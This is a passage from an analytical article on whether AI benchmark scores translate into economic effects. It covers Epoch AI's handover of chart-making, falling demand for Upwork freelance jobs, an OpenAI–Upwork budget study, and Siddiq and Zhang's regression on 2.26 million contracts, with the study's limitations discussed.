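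That test works only if rising scores reflect rising ability. Hong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train models for a benchmark, as a school might drill pupils for an entrance exam. Scores can then rise more than AI's usefulness does. One way to check is to see whether people give AI the tasks it has supposedly learned to do.

### Epoch hands over its charts

Epoch AI has partly handed over one such task, the basic chart-making that it dropped from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Hong and colleagues think the same will happen with other tasks once AI reaches the standard for human work, and that such a threshold may explain why economic effects lag behind scores. In a made-up example, a firm has five tasks, on which AI meets 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75% of the requirements. The firm hands over a task when AI meets 95% of its requirements. AI gains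 ten points on every task each half-year. After one year, the average has risen from 65% to 85%, but the firm has handed over only one task. It hands over the other four during the following year. The test is accurate and the firm hands over each task as soon as AI meets the threshold, but the score still rises well before most of the benefit arrives.

Epoch handed basic charts over to AI but not the kinds of work on which the models fell short. General reluctance to use AI can't explain a difference within one organisation, so the charts are better evidence than a single case would usually be.

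But Epoch is an unusually easy place to adopt AI. Its staff study the technology and test new models on their own work. They can also spot a bad chart quickly and redo it easily, whereas a hospital might not notice a faulty care plan until it harmed someone. Hong and colleagues don't say how long the handover took or how much time it saves.

### Small jobs and large AI projects on Upwork

Adoption should also be quick in freelance work. A client who can do a job with a chatbot doesn't hire anyone, and no company has to retrain its staff.

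*扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that in early 2026 Upwork's managers acknowledged such an effect on contracts of $500 or less. It also cites the data company Vollna's counts of Upwork job posts, which fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, including writing (by 32%), IT and networking (27%) and translation (20%). In the first half of 2026, entry-level jobs fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

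The steeper fall in entry-level jobs is what one would expect from the evaluations, since agents did much better on UpBench's simple jobs than on RLI's larger projects. The fall across nearly all categories is harder to attribute to AI. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork was getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google's search engine. If new clients tend to start with small jobs, losing them would also reduce entry-level work the most.

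On November 10, 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study comparing AI-related job posts with others from the same month and subcategory of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* presents the study as evidence of shifting demand and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports the main figures, which run to April 2026. AI-related posts had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, AI-related work took about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

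The larger budgets therefore seem to pay for more work rather than better-paid work. An increase of 41% in hours and 1.5% in the hourly rate would raise the cost of a project by

1.41 × 1.015 − 1 ≈ 43%,

not far from 52%. This is only a rough check, because the budgets and the hours come from different sets of contracts.

These figures show what clients pay for AI-related work, not how much work AI has taken over. They may fit the diffusion-lag explanation. A company that wants an AI tool for customer service may have to pay someone to build it, connect it to the company's order system, test it and write the instructions. If AI projects need that much human labour, slow adoption is unsurprising. But the study reports associations, so the AI label may not be what makes the projects bigger. Perhaps companies with large budgets are more interested in AI.

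Both publishers also benefit from the finding. OpenAI sells the technology, and Upwork would like investors to believe that AI brings it larger contracts. But according to PYMNTS, Upwork cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million and assumed that AI automation would speed up.

### 2.26 million contracts

Siddiq and Zhang (2026) offer a more independent test in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, since they work at the business school of the University of California, Los Angeles, and sell neither AI nor freelance labour. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers with 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, and asked whether, after ChatGPT's release, demand changed more in categories where AI should matter more.

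Each category has an exposure score, the share of an occupation's tasks that a person with a language model could do in half the time or less at equal quality. Siddiq and Zhang rescaled the scores so that the most exposed category, translation, has a score of 1. They then estimated

*y* = *a* + *bE* + *cP* + *θEP* + *u*.

Here *y* is the logarithm of one plus a freelancer's number of contracts in a quarter, *E* is exposure, *P* is 1 from the last quarter of 2022 onward and 0 before, and *u* is everything the model doesn't explain. The term *cP* accounts for changes that affect every category equally, such as a weak economy. The coefficient *θ* is the additional change in the most exposed category compared with an unexposed one.

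The estimate of *θ* is −0.0725, a relative fall of 7.0%. For the last four quarters the fall is 9.6%, so the effect has grown. More and less exposed categories had moved roughly in parallel before ChatGPT, which makes it more plausible that AI caused the later difference.

Siddiq and Zhang also examined how clients choose freelancers. They predicted demand from each freelancer's profile and hourly rate, then calculated how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed categories, the contribution of credentials, reputation and self-description fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. As they acknowledge, the fall largely follows from the drop in demand, so the increase in price's contribution is more informative. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, though this was clear only in the last four quarters. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients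 expect AI to even out the quality of work and so see less reason to pay for a strong CV. If so, AI was already changing this market by assisting freelancers, an effect that RLI's automation rate can't measure.

Several limitations call for caution. Everyone in the sample had at least one contract in 2022, so work that moved to newcomers would look like a fall in demand. Freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026 are missing, which probably makes the fall look smaller than it was. Siddiq and Zhang saw completed hires but not job posts, so they can't tell whether individual clients changed their minds or different clients came to the site. The evidence for the shift to cheaper freelancers is also weaker than the number of contracts suggests, because exposure varies only between 102 subcategories. When the researchers randomly shuffled the exposure scores, about 12% of the shuffles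 produced a shift at least as large as the recent one.

### Demand and test results by type of work

The study shows that demand fell more where exposure was higher, but exposure is not a test result. For several kinds of work, exposure is nearly the reverse of how well agents did by themselves on UpBench in 2025.

| Type of work on Upwork | Exposure, before rescaling | Jobs in the wider field that Claude Sonnet 4 completed on UpBench |
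|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.80 | 17% |
| Article and blog writing | 0.62 | 51% |
| Data entry | 0.21 | 21% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 0.18 | 56% |
| Back-end development | 0.05 | 68% |

The fields don't match exactly, and UpBench has few jobs in some of them. The contrast is probably also partly due to the two columns measuring different things. A translator may work twice as fast by correcting a machine's drafts, even if a client would reject most of the uncorrected drafts. Demand on Upwork seems to have followed the measure of assistance, but Siddiq and Zhang didn't compare demand with a measure of what AI can do alone. They could repeat the analysis with each category's pass rate in place of its exposure score. If demand had fallen most where agents pass most often, that would be much better evidence that scores on such tests predict economic effects.

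The timing is also awkward for anyone who wants to read effects off the scores. The period after ChatGPT's release has ten earlier quarters and four later ones, so the published estimates imply that the earlier coefficient averaged

(14 × −0.0725 − 4 × −0.1006) / 10 ≈ −0.061,

a fall of about 6%. Those quarters ended in March 2025. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models in the last year of that period, matched the experts in only 12.5% of comparisons on GDPval.

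One possible reason is that clients don't always need professional quality. Suppose a good translation of a supplier's brochure is worth $150 to a shopkeeper and costs $100, for a net benefit of $50. A clumsy translation from a chatbot is worth only $80 but costs almost nothing, so the shopkeeper uses the chatbot and the translator loses the job. Graders on GDPval or RLI would count the same translation as a failure.
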